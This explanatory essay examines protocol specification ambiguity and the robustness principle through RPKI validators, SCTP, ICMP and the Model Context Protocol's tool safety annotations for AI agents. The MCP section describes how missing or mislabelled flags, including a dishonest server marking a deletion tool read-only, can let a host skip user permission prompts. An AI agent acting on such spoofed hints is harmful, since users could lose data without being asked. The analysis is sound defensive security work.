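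The advice is unclear because "liberal" can mean several things. A 1996 version told programs to tolerate faulty input but, when in doubt, to "discard faulty input silently". Other engineers thought the principle meant programs should work out what the sender intended. In the invented file-storage protocol, suppose a deletion request arrives with the text `"false"` in `confirm_delete`, which defaults to true.

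| What the store does | Result for the user | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that the sender meant false | The folder disappears without a question | Nothing |
| Ignores the faulty field and applies the default | The store asks first | Nothing |
| Discards the whole request silently | The folder stays | Only that no reply came |
| Rejects the request with an error | The folder stays | That the field was malformed |

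A programmer could defend any of the first three as liberal, but only the first removes the protection. Tolerant software isn't always less safe. For example, Boulder accepted 1 for the critical flag, which made it stricter about issuing certificates.

### The case for tolerance

A growing network contains a lot of old software, some of which will never be updated. A new program that rejects every small mistake can't communicate with that software, and its users will probably blame the new program. Thomson and Schinazi argue against broad use of the principle but concede much of this. They write that a protocol in use is "immeasurably more useful than a perfect protocol specification", and that publishing early, despite flaws, probably helped the internet succeed.

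Basin and colleagues argue that loose standards leave room for innovation. This is a weaker reason to accept unclear input, because a specification can deliberately allow many valid forms of a message and still require programs to reject everything else.

The best example in favour of tolerating invalid input is BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. Networks pass on updates from their neighbours, sometimes without checking them. The 2006 specification required a network that received an invalid update to reset its connection with the neighbour that sent it. A reset discards every route learned over that connection, even if a distant network made the mistake. Thomson and Schinazi report that few programs followed this rule. Many treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and in 2015 a new RFC adopted this practice, with precise rules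 for each kind of error.

### How a tolerated mistake becomes a rule

The case against tolerance is that it hides mistakes until other software depends on them. A program sends something slightly wrong, receivers accept it, and nobody tells the programmer. Other programs copy the mistake. Eventually, whatever the specification requires, new programs have to accept it too, or their users can't reach much of the network.

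Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS. A client's opening message can list optional features, called extensions, in any order. The specification allowed the last extension to be empty, but some widely used servers dropped the connection when it was. Client programmers had to learn about this bug and arrange their messages to avoid it. The example fits the argument imperfectly, since the faulty servers were too strict, but it shows how working around a bug can turn it into an unwritten rule.

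They describe two stable outcomes. In one, most existing programs enforce the specification, so a new program's mistakes show up as soon as someone tries it. In the other, most programs tolerate mistakes, so a strict new program looks broken. The forum user was worried about the second outcome when complaining that people would cite Boulder as proof that 1 was valid.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend maintaining the standard instead. A programmer who finds an unclear passage should report it, the standards group should revise the text, and everyone should update their software. In the meantime, programs should treat undefined cases as fatal errors so that somebody notices. For this to work, programmers writing new software need to encounter a strict program early, and the error has to reach someone who can fix the fault. Thomson and Schinazi limit the advice to software that people can update.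 The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some in the IETF doubted that the advice applied so widely.

They also want specifications to define in advance how programs handle unrecognized values. For example, a rule to ignore unrecognized cookie values would have let websites adopt `SameSite=None` without losing cookies in older versions of Chrome.

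### A standard that demanded tolerance

BGP has no built-in way to check whether a network may announce the addresses it claims, so a network can attract traffic meant for someone else. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) makes this check possible by having address holders publish signed statements naming the network that may announce their addresses. Programs called validators download these statements from about a hundred servers, check the signatures and pass the results to routers.

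Validators usually download the statements over HTTPS, which is HTTP protected by TLS. *The RPKI Repository Delta Protocol (RRDP)* (RFC 8182; Bruijnzeels et al., 2017) states that the validator SHOULD check the server's certificate and log any problem, but MUST continue to retrieve the data even if the certificate is expired or otherwise invalid. An earlier draft, shown in slides from an IETF meeting, had only a SHOULD for continuing.

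This rule would be dangerous in a web browser, but it was defensible for RPKI. RPKI statements are signed, so a validator can detect a forgery whatever server it came from. Certificate errors were often simple configuration mistakes. The older download method, rsync, didn't secure the connection at all, so continuing after a failed certificate check was no less safe than using rsync.

An attacker who intercepts the connection can still withhold new statements or resend old ones, as Bruijnzeels acknowledged. Refusing the connection doesn't fully solve this, because the validator then relies on its stored copy, which is also old. An attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block it too.

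### Why no current program obeys

Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, tested Routinator, rpki-client and Fort, the three validators used by nearly all networks that validate RPKI data. They set up a valid RPKI server and gave it a self-signed certificate, an expired one, a malformed one and then none. All three validators stopped retrieving data, despite the specification's requirement that they MUST continue.

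An older validator, made by RIPE NCC, the regional registry for internet addresses, had followed RFC 8182. Bruijnzeels and one of his co-authors worked at RIPE NCC when the RFC came out. In July 2020 the validator's behaviour received a vulnerability number, CVE-2020-16163. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-16163* (2020), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.1 out of 10. The US government's vulnerability database marks the entry as disputed. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-16163 Detail* (2020), third parties assert that RFC 8182 "intentionally permitted" the behaviour. The RFC actually required it, which makes their case stronger.

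By then Bruijnzeels had changed his mind. In a March 2020 message quoted in *what to do when the CRL is hosed?* (Snijders, 2020), he recalled that the group had relied on signed data and thought people made too many mistakes with HTTPS. He believed this argument no longer held now that Let's Encrypt issued certificates free and automatically. Snijders, who also worked on validators, agreed and thought server operators should be responsible for configuring HTTPS correctly.

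The signatures protect users only if validators also check that they have the complete set of files, using a signed list called a manifest. Snijders found a problem with this check too. When he replaced one file with junk, a validator could detect that the file no longer matched the manifest. If the validator carried on with the remaining files, it produced 11 statements instead of about 19. An incomplete set can be worse than none, because a genuine route looks forged if a broad statement survives and the one authorising the real network is missing. Routers normally accept a route if no statement covers its addresses.

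So the rule was sound only if validators did checks that some of them weren't doing. The stricter rules that followed applied to the data. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, one missing file now counts as a failure. Su, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *Requirements for Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Relying Parties* that after a failed download, a validator issues a warning and keeps using stored copies until they go stale.

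Others in the working group still defended the original design. Randy Bush (2020) reminded the group that it had chosen not to depend on secure connections, and that interference should be detectable rather than impossible. A month later, in *nlnet rp and rsync*, Bush (2020) thought one validator was right to check the full certificate chain, but noted that a single expired certificate could then stop the download. A reply in *nlnet rp and rsync* countered that every internet operator has to run an HTTPS server anyway, and that rsync was more fragile because operators had less experience with it.

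Later measurements suggest that refusing bad certificates causes little disruption. In January 2025 Jacobsen and colleagues collected 65 certificates from RPKI servers, of which 62 were valid, two had expired and one was self-signed. By comparison, 10 of the 99 download addresses they tried were permanently offline. Strict validators may partly explain the low number of bad certificates, since they give operators a reason to renew on time.

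In another case, the same three programs are more tolerant than the standard. An RFC requires all RPKI objects to use a single encoding, DER, but none of the programs enforces this. Jacobsen and colleagues found 1,627 objects, about 0.3 per cent of the total, that broke the rule. Rejecting them would have affected 1,952 blocks of addresses. The programmers apparently had practical reasons for ignoring both rules by refusing bad certificates and accepting non-DER encodings.

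The certificate rule remains in RFC 8182. The two RFCs that have updated it deal with other matters, and Su and colleagues' draft from June 2026 still refers programmers to it. A newcomer who follows the text will therefore repeat the behaviour for which the older validator received a vulnerability number. This supports Thomson and Schinazi's case for maintaining specifications, but not their case against tolerance, because RFC 8182's rule for bad certificates was explicit.

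A proposed replacement also keeps the original reasoning. *Erik Synchronization Protocol for RPKI* (2026), a draft that Snijders co-wrote, lets validators download from servers run by anyone. Validators SHOULD use HTTPS unless they can't establish a secure connection to any of their configured servers. But they MUST check that every file matches its expected hash, so the safety of the data doesn't depend on the connection.

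### Laxness with nothing to exploit

Advocates of strict parsing can also exaggerate the risks. In June 2026 the vulnerability number CVE-2026-8762 was withdrawn. The notice, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8762* (2026), names no product. It describes "parser-strictness defects" but no exploitable disagreement, in any tested configuration, about where one message ends and the next begins.

The HTTP and JSON attacks relied on two parsers reading the same input differently, but in this case the investigators found no second parser that an attacker could use that way. Their conclusion covers only the configurations they tested, and a company could later put a different proxy in front of the same software. The notice still calls the lax parsing a defect, and it makes sense to fix such a defect before other programs start to depend on it.

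### Who pays for a rejected message?

Both sides want senders to follow the specification and receivers to withstand attacks. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will fix a faulty sender. Thomson and Schinazi say the tolerant view comes from assuming that nobody can change a system as large as the internet. Rejecting a message only cuts people off when that assumption is true of a particular system, but when senders can be fixed, accepting the message removes the reason to fix them.

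The person who made the mistake often doesn't pay for either choice.

| Fault | Who can fix it | Who pays if the receiver rejects | Who pays if the receiver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invalid BGP update | The network that created it | Two neighbours that lose all the routes they shared | Networks that receive the bad value next |
| An expired certificate on an RPKI server | The server's operator | Address holders who lose protection against false routes | Networks that act on withheld or outdated statements |
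| Text in `confirm_delete` | The client's programmer | A user who can't delete a folder | A user who may lose one |

In the RPKI row, failing closed keeps one protection on but can eventually turn another off. If a validator refuses a suspicious server and its stored statements expire, routers have nothing to check the addresses they covered against and will normally accept a false route. For `confirm_delete`, rejection is the better choice because retrying a deletion is easier than recovering a folder.

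A programmer can't easily be strict alone, because the first browser to reject a common mistake loses users to browsers that accept it, while everyone who writes a browser later benefits. Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge that several programs may have to enforce a check before it has much effect.

Jacobsen and colleagues propose enforcing checks only where security or operation requires them, and making standards stricter for issuers of RPKI objects than for recipients. This is close to Postel's original advice and has the same weakness. As they observe, issuers have less reason to follow the rules if validators accept their objects anyway. RFC 8182's instruction to log certificate errors didn't solve this, because the log is on the validator's machine and not with the server operator, who can renew the certificate. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a service that looks for faulty objects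 and unreachable servers and notifies the people responsible. This lets a validator accept a harmless mistake without hiding it from the person who made it, although an operator can ignore a notification more easily than a rejection.

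## How often is the specification itself at fault?

The cases so far include both unclear rules and clear rules that programmers broke. JSON's specification permitted both of the conflicting readings in CouchDB, while Kestrel and the proxy in front of it broke a clear rule about line endings. These cases can't show which fault is more common, because people tend to write up the dramatic ones.

In a study of about 50 RFCs on RPKI, Jacobsen and colleagues tried to count how often the specification itself is at fault. Their finding that no current validator obeys RFC 8182's certificate rule came from this study.

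### Tracing RPKI failures back to the text

Earlier researchers had mostly treated the RFCs as correct and looked for programs that departed from them. Jacobsen and colleagues started with failures and worked back to the wording. They used five sources:

- 22 research publications, seven of which described relevant issues
- 40 registered vulnerabilities
- 601 reports on GitHub about the validators Routinator, rpki-client and Fort
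- differential fuzzing, in which a program automatically altered valid RPKI objects, gave each one to all three validators and looked for different results
- a crawler that downloaded live data from RPKI servers

The fuzzer produced about 20 million test objects. Within a minute, more than 99 per cent of the differences it reported were duplicates. The researchers merged reports that had the same cause, searched the RFCs for related passages and judged by hand whether the text had contributed to the differences.

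| Source | Issues after merging | Traced to the RFCs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research publications | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| Registered vulnerabilities | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| GitHub reports | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Differential fuzzing | 61 | 23 | 38% |
| Crawl of live servers | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Some issues appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The fuzzing row is probably the best guide to how often the specification is at fault, because it doesn't depend on what somebody chose to report. The paper describes all 61 of these inconsistencies as previously undocumented, although its table lists one that overlaps with earlier reports.

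The other 38 inconsistencies arose because a validator did not follow a clear requirement. In 20 cases it failed to check a value that the RFCs restrict, and in 16 it accepted content that they forbid. By the study's count, programmers who departed from clear text caused more of the inconsistencies than flawed text did. The abstract describes the findings as systemic problems in the standards, "not isolated coding errors", which fits the 23 inconsistencies caused by flawed text much better than these 38.

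The paper's table attributes 12 of the 32 registered vulnerabilities (38 per cent) to the RFCs, but its introduction attributes only 7 (22 per cent). It also gives a figure of 24 of 52 "previously known" vulnerabilities, which matches no row of the table. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures.

### Five kinds of flaw

Jacobsen and colleagues identified 12 flaws in the RFCs, eight of them new. Because one flaw can cause several inconsistencies, the 12 can account for 23. The researchers sorted the flaws into five kinds, which can overlap.

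| Kind of flaw | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements | One passage bans unlisted certificate extensions, and another lets programs ignore them | Validators treat unusual extensions differently |
| Unspecified case | No rule covers an update that lists the same object twice | Routinator downloads a full copy, rpki-client switches to the older rsync method, and Fort ignores the duplicate |
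| Vagueness | Validators should limit how long a chain of servers they follow, but the RFC suggests no number | rpki-client stops at 11, Fort at 30 and Routinator at 31 |
| Complexity | Several RFCs contain rules about keeping servers available, and one forbids operators from deliberately limiting access | Some operators limit access anyway to protect their servers |
| Infeasible requirement | All objects must use the DER encoding | No validator enforces the rule, since doing so would reject otherwise valid objects |

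In this classification, an unspecified case is a gap, and conflicting requirements usually create a fork. An infeasible requirement may be clear, but programmers disobey it because obeying would do more harm, so it is neither a gap nor a fork.

### The extension that MUST be absent and MAY be ignored

*A Profile for X.509 PKIX Resource Certificates* (RFC 6487; Huston, Michaelson and Loomans, 2012) contains the conflict over extensions. An extension is additional information in a certificate. The issuer marks each extension as critical or non-critical, and a program that doesn't recognise a critical extension has to reject the certificate.

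Suppose an address registry issues a certificate with a non-critical extension that the RFC never mentions. According to the introduction, "Any extensions not explicitly mentioned MUST be absent", so the certificate is invalid. But according to the later section on extensions, a program MAY ignore a non-critical extension it doesn't recognise, so it could accept the certificate.

The passages are hard to reconcile by applying the first to issuers and the second to validators, because the RFC's introduction also requires validators to check that a certificate conforms to the profile. A validator that follows this requirement has to reject the certificate, while one that relies on the MAY can accept it.

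David Mandelberg reported the contradiction in March 2012, the month after publication. According to *RFC Errata*, he pointed to a third passage that rules out any other extensions, critical or not, and proposed that programs reject them all. The IETF rejected the report in May 2013 because such a technical change needed to go through the consensus process. That procedural reason is fair, but a programmer who looks up the report sees the word "Rejected" and could easily conclude that the text is fine. The IETF rejected another of Mandelberg's reports on the RFC the same day, noting that there might be an issue to address in a revision.

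Jacobsen and colleagues tested how the three validators handle extensions that the RPKI profile doesn't list.

| Extension in the certificate | Routinator | rpki-client | Fort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, non-critical and well formed | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unknown and non-critical, with contents that can't be decoded | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unknown and present twice | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
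| Critical and outside the profile, but known to the OpenSSL library | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The validators agree in the first row, where the two passages directly contradict each other. They differ in the surrounding cases, partly because RFC 6487 builds on a more general certificate standard without explaining how the two sets of rules combine. For example, the general standard forbids duplicate extensions, but a programmer could think that permission to ignore an unknown extension also covers a second copy. The difference in the last row comes from reused code, because rpki-client uses OpenSSL for the first check and OpenSSL recognises some extensions that rpki-client can't process.

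Another unclear passage in RFC 6487 bans any "fields" the RFC doesn't list, but the RFC never defines the word. A certificate's issuer field can hold several attributes, such as a common name and an organisation name. RFC 6487 requires the common name, allows a serial number and doesn't mention the organisation name. Amazon's certificates included an organisation name. Fort's programmers took the ban to cover attributes, so Fort treated more than 6,000 blocks of Amazon addresses as having no RPKI protection, while Routinator accepted the certificates.

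The Amazon problem disappeared after researchers disclosed it, but the specification's wording remains, and rpki-client now rejects such certificates, as Fort does. Fort has about 5 per cent of installations and rpki-client about 21 per cent, so another company that made Amazon's choice today could lose protection on roughly a quarter of installations. *RPKI Terminology* (Yan, Bruijnzeels and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting definitions of common RPKI terms in one document because people who work with the system use them inconsistently.

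### Did the wording cause the difference?

The conference reviewers who accepted the RPKI paper were concerned that validators might differ because their programmers made different legitimate choices, and that some of those differences might not affect security. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that validators are meant to give the same verdict on the same data, so a difference in verdicts is a security problem even if nobody has found a way to exploit it. They therefore count specification text as flawed if it permits different verdicts.

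This is a reasonable standard for a system that decides which routes to trust, but it doesn't show that better wording would have changed what a program did. A stricter test is whether the programs would still differ if the RFC were fixed.

For the Amazon certificates, a definition of "field" would probably have settled the matter. A clearer specification would not have prevented another of the 12 flaws. RPKI identifies networks by number, and the RFCs don't state which numbers are valid. The researchers sent a number encoded as eight bits that were all 1. This encoding allows negative integers, so the value means −1, and Routinator and rpki-client rejected it. Fort ignored the sign and read 255, a valid network number. If the RFC had required a non-negative number, Fort would still have accepted the value because it decoded it incorrectly.

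The specification is only partly at fault in the case of RFC 8360, which introduced an alternative set of validation rules in 2018. Its text is flawed because it replaced a passage of RFC 6487 without acknowledging that another RFC had already amended that passage in 2014. But rpki-client rejects certificates that use the new rules because it has never supported them, and Fort rejects some because of what the researchers call a bug. *Revision of the RPKI Validation Algorithm* (Snijders, Buehler and Maddison, 2025) proposed making RFC 8360 obsolete, but the IETF working group's page, *SIDR Operations (sidrops)*, lists the draft as expired.

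The study's two newly registered vulnerabilities were ordinary coding errors. One validator crashed on a badly encoded character and the other on an empty list. They matter to anyone running the software, but they don't support the argument about specifications.

The inconsistencies also had little effect on live data. When the researchers ran all three validators in January 2025, most differences were brief and arose because the data had changed between downloads. Only two causes persisted, one affecting up to five entries in the validators' output and the other affecting 11. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the small effect to the limited variety in current RPKI data, and warn that an operator could trigger a dormant inconsistency with a change that the RFCs allow. Amazon's certificates are an example of how this can happen.

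### What the 379 entries under CWE-436 count

MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* (2006), catalogue entry CWE-436, might seem a better source for a general rate. A November 2026 listing links 379 vulnerabilities to it.

The entry classifies vulnerabilities by what went wrong between two pieces of software, regardless of why they differed. It therefore includes cases where the specification was unclear, where a programmer broke a clear rule, and where no public specification applied.

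Recent entries show how wide the category is. The mail-parser library stopped saving an email's attachments when it reached a malformed one, so a scanner that examined only the saved files could miss a malicious attachment further down. Eclipse BaSyx, which controls access to industrial data, checked permissions against the decoded web address but used the undecoded one to choose what to return. Neither record gives a specification as the cause, and the second conflict was between two parts of the same software.

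The total of 379 is also a poor count of interpretation conflicts. MITRE advises people to use narrower entries where they fit, so people may file similar cases under those entries. The listing also counts records, and mail-parser has two from the same day. Tracing all 379 to their causes, as Jacobsen and colleagues did for RPKI, would still cover only differences that somebody had noticed and registered as vulnerabilities.

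### Why failures can't give a rate for ambiguities

Even a perfect study of failures would leave out the unclear passages that everyone happened to read correctly. It could therefore estimate how many failures come from unclear text, but not how often unclear text leads to failure.

The RPKI study found 12 flaws that caused trouble, but it can't show what share of all flawed passages do so. The 12 would be half of the total if the 50 RFCs contain 24 flawed passages, or one in a hundred if they contain 1,200. Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately left out harmless ambiguities, so their data can't settle which is closer. Leaving them out was sensible for finding problems worth fixing, because it avoided filling the results with typing errors and theoretical complaints.

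Selection also affects their answer to the first question. Differential fuzzing can't detect a mistake that all three validators share. Fort and rpki-client both rely on OpenSSL for some checks, so they are more likely to agree, rightly or wrongly. The mix of inconsistencies also depends on which objects the fuzzer altered and how. The 38 per cent therefore applies to three programs under one set of tests, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for web browsers or mail servers.

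To answer the second question, researchers would first list the unclear passages in the specification and then check how independent programmers had read them.

### An ambiguity that two programs avoided

Work on SCTP comes closer to this design. SCTP is an alternative to TCP that carries data in applications such as Discord and Microsoft Teams. Each side of a connection chooses a random number, called a verification tag, that the other side must include in its packets. An outsider who can't see the traffic doesn't know the tag, so the receiver can discard forged packets.

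In *A Formal Analysis of SCTP*, Ginesin, von Hippel and colleagues (2024) looked for unclear passages in RFC 9260, the current SCTP specification. One passage covers a program that receives an opening message, called INIT, while a connection is still being set up. The program must reply "using the same parameters it sent in its original INIT chunk". A reader could think that these parameters include the reply's verification tag, but that tag has to come from the INIT that has just arrived.

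Researchers used a language-processing program to confirm that a passage in the SCTP specification had two plausible readings, and the lead RFC author told them which was correct. They then modelled the wrong reading and searched the model automatically for attacks. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (von Hippel, 2025) reports that, under this reading, an outsider with precise timing could leave a connection open on one side but not the other.

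Source code review and testing showed that neither the Linux nor the FreeBSD version of SCTP had made the mistake. This is weaker evidence that the text is clear than it seems, because the RFC's lead author co-wrote the FreeBSD version and already knew what the sentence meant. Only the Linux version offers much evidence of how an outsider would read it.

A second passage required programs to check the tag but did not specify whether this check should come before others. Von Hippel's model showed that the wrong order could let an outsider disrupt a new connection. The IETF accepted a correction in March 2025, which *RFC Errata* classifies as editorial. The same list contains no correction for the first passage.

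An older fault in the SCTP specification did reach real programs. Before RFC 9260, a program that received an invalid opening message during an existing connection was supposed to reply with an order to abort. According to Ginesin and colleagues, the older RFCs didn't specify which tag the reply should carry. Some programs, including Linux, used the connection's real tag, so an outsider who forged an invalid opening message could make one side send the other a valid order to close the connection. The flaw became CVE-2021-3772. A footnote in the same paper describes the older RFC as requiring the real tag, which would make the text wrong rather than incomplete.

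Linux's programmers avoided one mistake that the SCTP text invites but made another. Two passages are far too few to estimate how often specifications are at fault, especially since the researchers were looking for wording that could be dangerous.

### Thirty-nine readings of one RFC

An earlier study, *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai and colleagues, 2020), had many more programmers. It examined programs that 39 graduate students had written from the specification of ICMP, a simple 1981 protocol that the `ping` tool uses to check whether another computer responds. Of the 39 programs, 24 answered a `ping` from Linux correctly, 14 answered wrongly and one didn't compile.

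The sentence defining the ICMP checksum gave particular trouble. The checksum is a number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect damage. The specification states where the calculation starts but not where it ends. The students interpreted this in seven ways, ranging from part of the header to the whole message. Some used a fixed number such as 2 or 36.

Only about five of the 14 faulty programs had a checksum problem, so some of the seven interpretations must have worked in the test. Those five are about one in eight of all the programs. This is an upper limit on how many failed because of the checksum sentence, since a student can read it correctly and still get the checksum wrong. More had errors in the message headers, and some put bytes in the wrong order. Yen and colleagues present the failures as evidence of an ambiguous specification, but mistakes like these are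 also common among people learning to write network software.

The students' figure is the closest one here to a failure rate for a single ambiguous sentence. It comes from one class, and professional programmers would probably do better, if only because they would test against existing software before release. Such testing usually catches a wrong checksum, because `ping` gets no valid answer, but it can miss a misread safety flag.

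## Do the safety flags on AI agents' tools mean the same to everyone?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search a mailbox or delete a folder. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a specification for connecting agents to tools. Since March 2025, it has included four safety flags that describe what a tool does. Programmers disagree about what some of the flags mean, what to assume when one is absent, and whether to act on them.

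MCP involves hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A client is a connector inside the host that connects to one server, and the server supplies the tools, as AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, explains. When the model calls a tool, the host can ask the user for permission before the client sends the call to the server. Many people say "client" when they mean the whole host, because the two usually come as one product. Developers tend to build on an SDK, a software library that implements the protocol.

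### Four flags, two cautious values

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls these flags tool annotations. A server may send any or none of them with each tool's description. The definitions below come from the MCP schema.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Cautious value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | false | Always |
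| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; false means it only adds things | true | true | Only when `readOnlyHint` is false |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | false | Only when `readOnlyHint` is false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does | true | true | Always |

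If a tool's author sets no flags, MCP defaults each one to its cautious value. That value is false for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, but true for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. Go initializes every boolean to false, which is safe when a programmer forgets to set `InsecureSkipVerify` but gives the wrong default for the last two MCP flags.

`idempotentHint` matters when a reply goes missing. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a program that pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgement and tries again, so the invoice is paid twice. A client that wrongly treats a payment tool as idempotent could make this mistake. An idempotent tool can still be destructive. For example, deleting a file destroys data, but deleting it twice has no more effect than deleting it once.

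If a tool is read-only, `destructiveHint` has no meaning. Trofimov and Novikov counted the annotations on 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry and found `destructiveHint` set on 65.8 per cent of the tools but applicable to only 12.9 per cent. One publisher dominates the sample, so these figures may mostly reflect its habits.

### One unannotated tool, two clients

Suppose an MCP server for an invented file-storage protocol offers a tool called `delete_folder` and sends no annotations. Two hosts share a policy of asking the user before any change that may be destructive, repeating a failed call only if the tool is idempotent, and treating output from an open-world tool with suspicion. One host's client applies the specification's defaults, while the other's treats every missing flag as false.

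| Flag | Client that applies the defaults | Client that treats absent as false |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false: the tool may change something | The same |
| `destructiveHint` | true: the host asks the user | false: the host deletes the folder without asking |
| `idempotentHint` | false: the host doesn't retry | The same |
| `openWorldHint` | true: the host checks the output for untrusted content | false: the host accepts the output |

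The second client gets two flags right by luck, so a programmer who tested it only with `readOnlyHint` would conclude that it handled absent flags correctly. Assuming that every absent flag is true would be no better, because the client would then treat `delete_folder` as read-only.

The fault here is in the client, since the schema specifies all four defaults. It does this with a line such as "Default: true" under each flag, without a requirement keyword. The same schema does use a requirement keyword for `resultType`, a field that results from MCP servers now carry. Clients MUST treat this field as "complete" if an older server leaves it out.

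smg-mcp, a Rust library for writing MCP clients, treats missing safety flags in two different ways. If a server sends an annotations object with no flags in it, the library fills in the MCP specification's defaults, and its approval rule requires the user's permission. If the server sends no annotations object at all, a second function uses Rust's default for booleans, which sets all four flags to false, and the approval rule doesn't require permission. A comment in the code describes the defaults as conservative, but the test of "conservative defaults" covers only the first case. Users lose a permission prompt only if an application relies on the second function.

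Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applies a stricter rule. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex asks for approval unless a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or marked non-destructive and closed-world. The table compares this with smg-mcp's approval rule, assuming that an application uses the second function when the annotations are missing.

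| What the server sends | smg-mcp | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| An annotations object with no flags | Approval required | Asks |
| No annotations object | No approval required | Asks |
| Only `destructiveHint: false` | No approval required | Asks |
| `readOnlyHint: true` with `destructiveHint: true` | No approval required | Asks |

Only the second row shows a departure from the schema. Both programs conform in the third row, because MCP has no rule about which combinations of flags call for a prompt. In the fourth, smg-mcp follows the schema's text closely, because `destructiveHint` doesn't apply to a read-only tool. Codex CLI's caution still makes sense, since a tool's author who set both flags to true has probably set one by mistake.

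### What libraries do to a flag on the way

Go's option for omitting empty fields, which can drop a deliberate false, has also affected MCP's annotations. In May 2025, pottekkat (2025) fixed a Go library that could not send a false annotation. If a developer set `destructiveHint: false` on a tool that only adds records, the library dropped the flag, and a client that followed the schema then assumed it was true. The mistake failed closed, causing an unnecessary prompt.

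A reviewer suggested always sending the flags instead. pottekkat objected that unset flags would then be sent as false. A tool whose author hadn't set `destructiveHint` would be marked as only adding things. The library now uses a type that can be true, false or empty. The official C# SDK does the same, as Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* shows. According to the documentation of brontes, a Rust library, another Go library called ophis still omits an explicit false in some parts of its code.

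MCP's official Go SDK took the reviewer's approach for two flags, `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`. It now always sends them, because some clients require every field to be true or false. This is fairly safe, since both flags default to false. But a client that receives false can no longer tell whether the tool's author chose it. The developers list this as a flaw in their notes and would prefer a type that allows an empty value for all four flags.

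ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools from a Harvard laboratory, reverses MCP's defaults by setting `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false unless something overrides them. The reason given in the code, that most of the tools query databases, is sensible, and the library overrides the values for tools that run Python code. But someone who adds a tool that writes data has to remember to override them too. If they forget, the client receives an explicit claim that the tool is safe and doesn't apply MCP's cautious defaults.

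Developers had few examples to copy. The MCP project maintains an example server called Everything, meant to show what the protocol can do. Only one of its 18 tools had annotations when olaservo (2026) proposed annotating them all in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. The project merged the change on 17 May 2026, almost 14 months after the flags first appeared.

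Even when a flag is explicit, the code that reads it can get it backwards. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which should leave out every tool that can write. While moving the server to the official Go SDK, programmers dropped a "not" from the condition that filters the tools, so the code skipped the read-only tools instead.

### What counts as destructive?

Even a flag that arrives intact can mean different things to its sender and receiver. MCP's schema contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. OpenAI refers developers of ChatGPT apps to that schema for the official definitions, but gives them a different test, telling them to set `destructiveHint` to true when a tool can cause irreversible or hard-to-reverse outcomes.

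| Tool | Does it only add things? | Is it hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email | Yes, so `destructiveHint` is false | Yes, so `destructiveHint` is true |
| Renames a document that keeps its old versions | No, so `destructiveHint` is true | No, so `destructiveHint` is false |

The email tool is the more worrying case because an author who follows MCP's wording can reasonably mark it as non-destructive, and a host that prompts only for destructive tools will then send messages without asking. Yao and colleagues use a third definition, which covers sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands as well as irreversibly deleting or overwriting data. This is probably the closest to what a user would want to be asked about.

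`openWorldHint` has a similar problem. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, acknowledges that "external" could mean outside a company's network or outside the user's machine. A tool that searches the company's internal wiki is therefore open-world only under the second reading. Both flags contain what Dang and colleagues call forks. The post recommends treating anything considered external to the tool as a possible source of untrusted content, but the tool's author still has to decide what that includes.

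OpenAI has at least dealt with absent flags in its own product. MCP makes all annotations optional, but ChatGPT's submission form requires three of them, leaving out `idempotentHint`, according to the error message quoted in *MCP submission blocked*. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a reviewer who wanted every value to be true or false, "not null", with a justification based on what the tool does. OpenAI's rules for apps list missing or incorrect annotations as a common reason for rejection. OpenAI can enforce these requirements, as Google could for Android's `exported` setting, but they don't help users of other hosts, which may connect to servers OpenAI has never reviewed.

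### What is an untrusted hint worth?

A server writes its own annotations, so a dishonest server can label a deletion tool read-only. MCP's designers debated this from the start. According to the blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether.

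They compromised by making every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The schema adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The blog makes a reasonable case for this design. A company that runs its own servers can rely on their annotations, while someone who installs a stranger's server can treat its annotations as information. Optional annotations also made it easy for developers to start writing servers. A host that needs a guarantee should get it from something the server can't influence, such as a sandbox or network controls. The blog concedes that the result is uneven, since many servers ship without annotations and "clients vary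 in how strictly they honor the pessimistic defaults".

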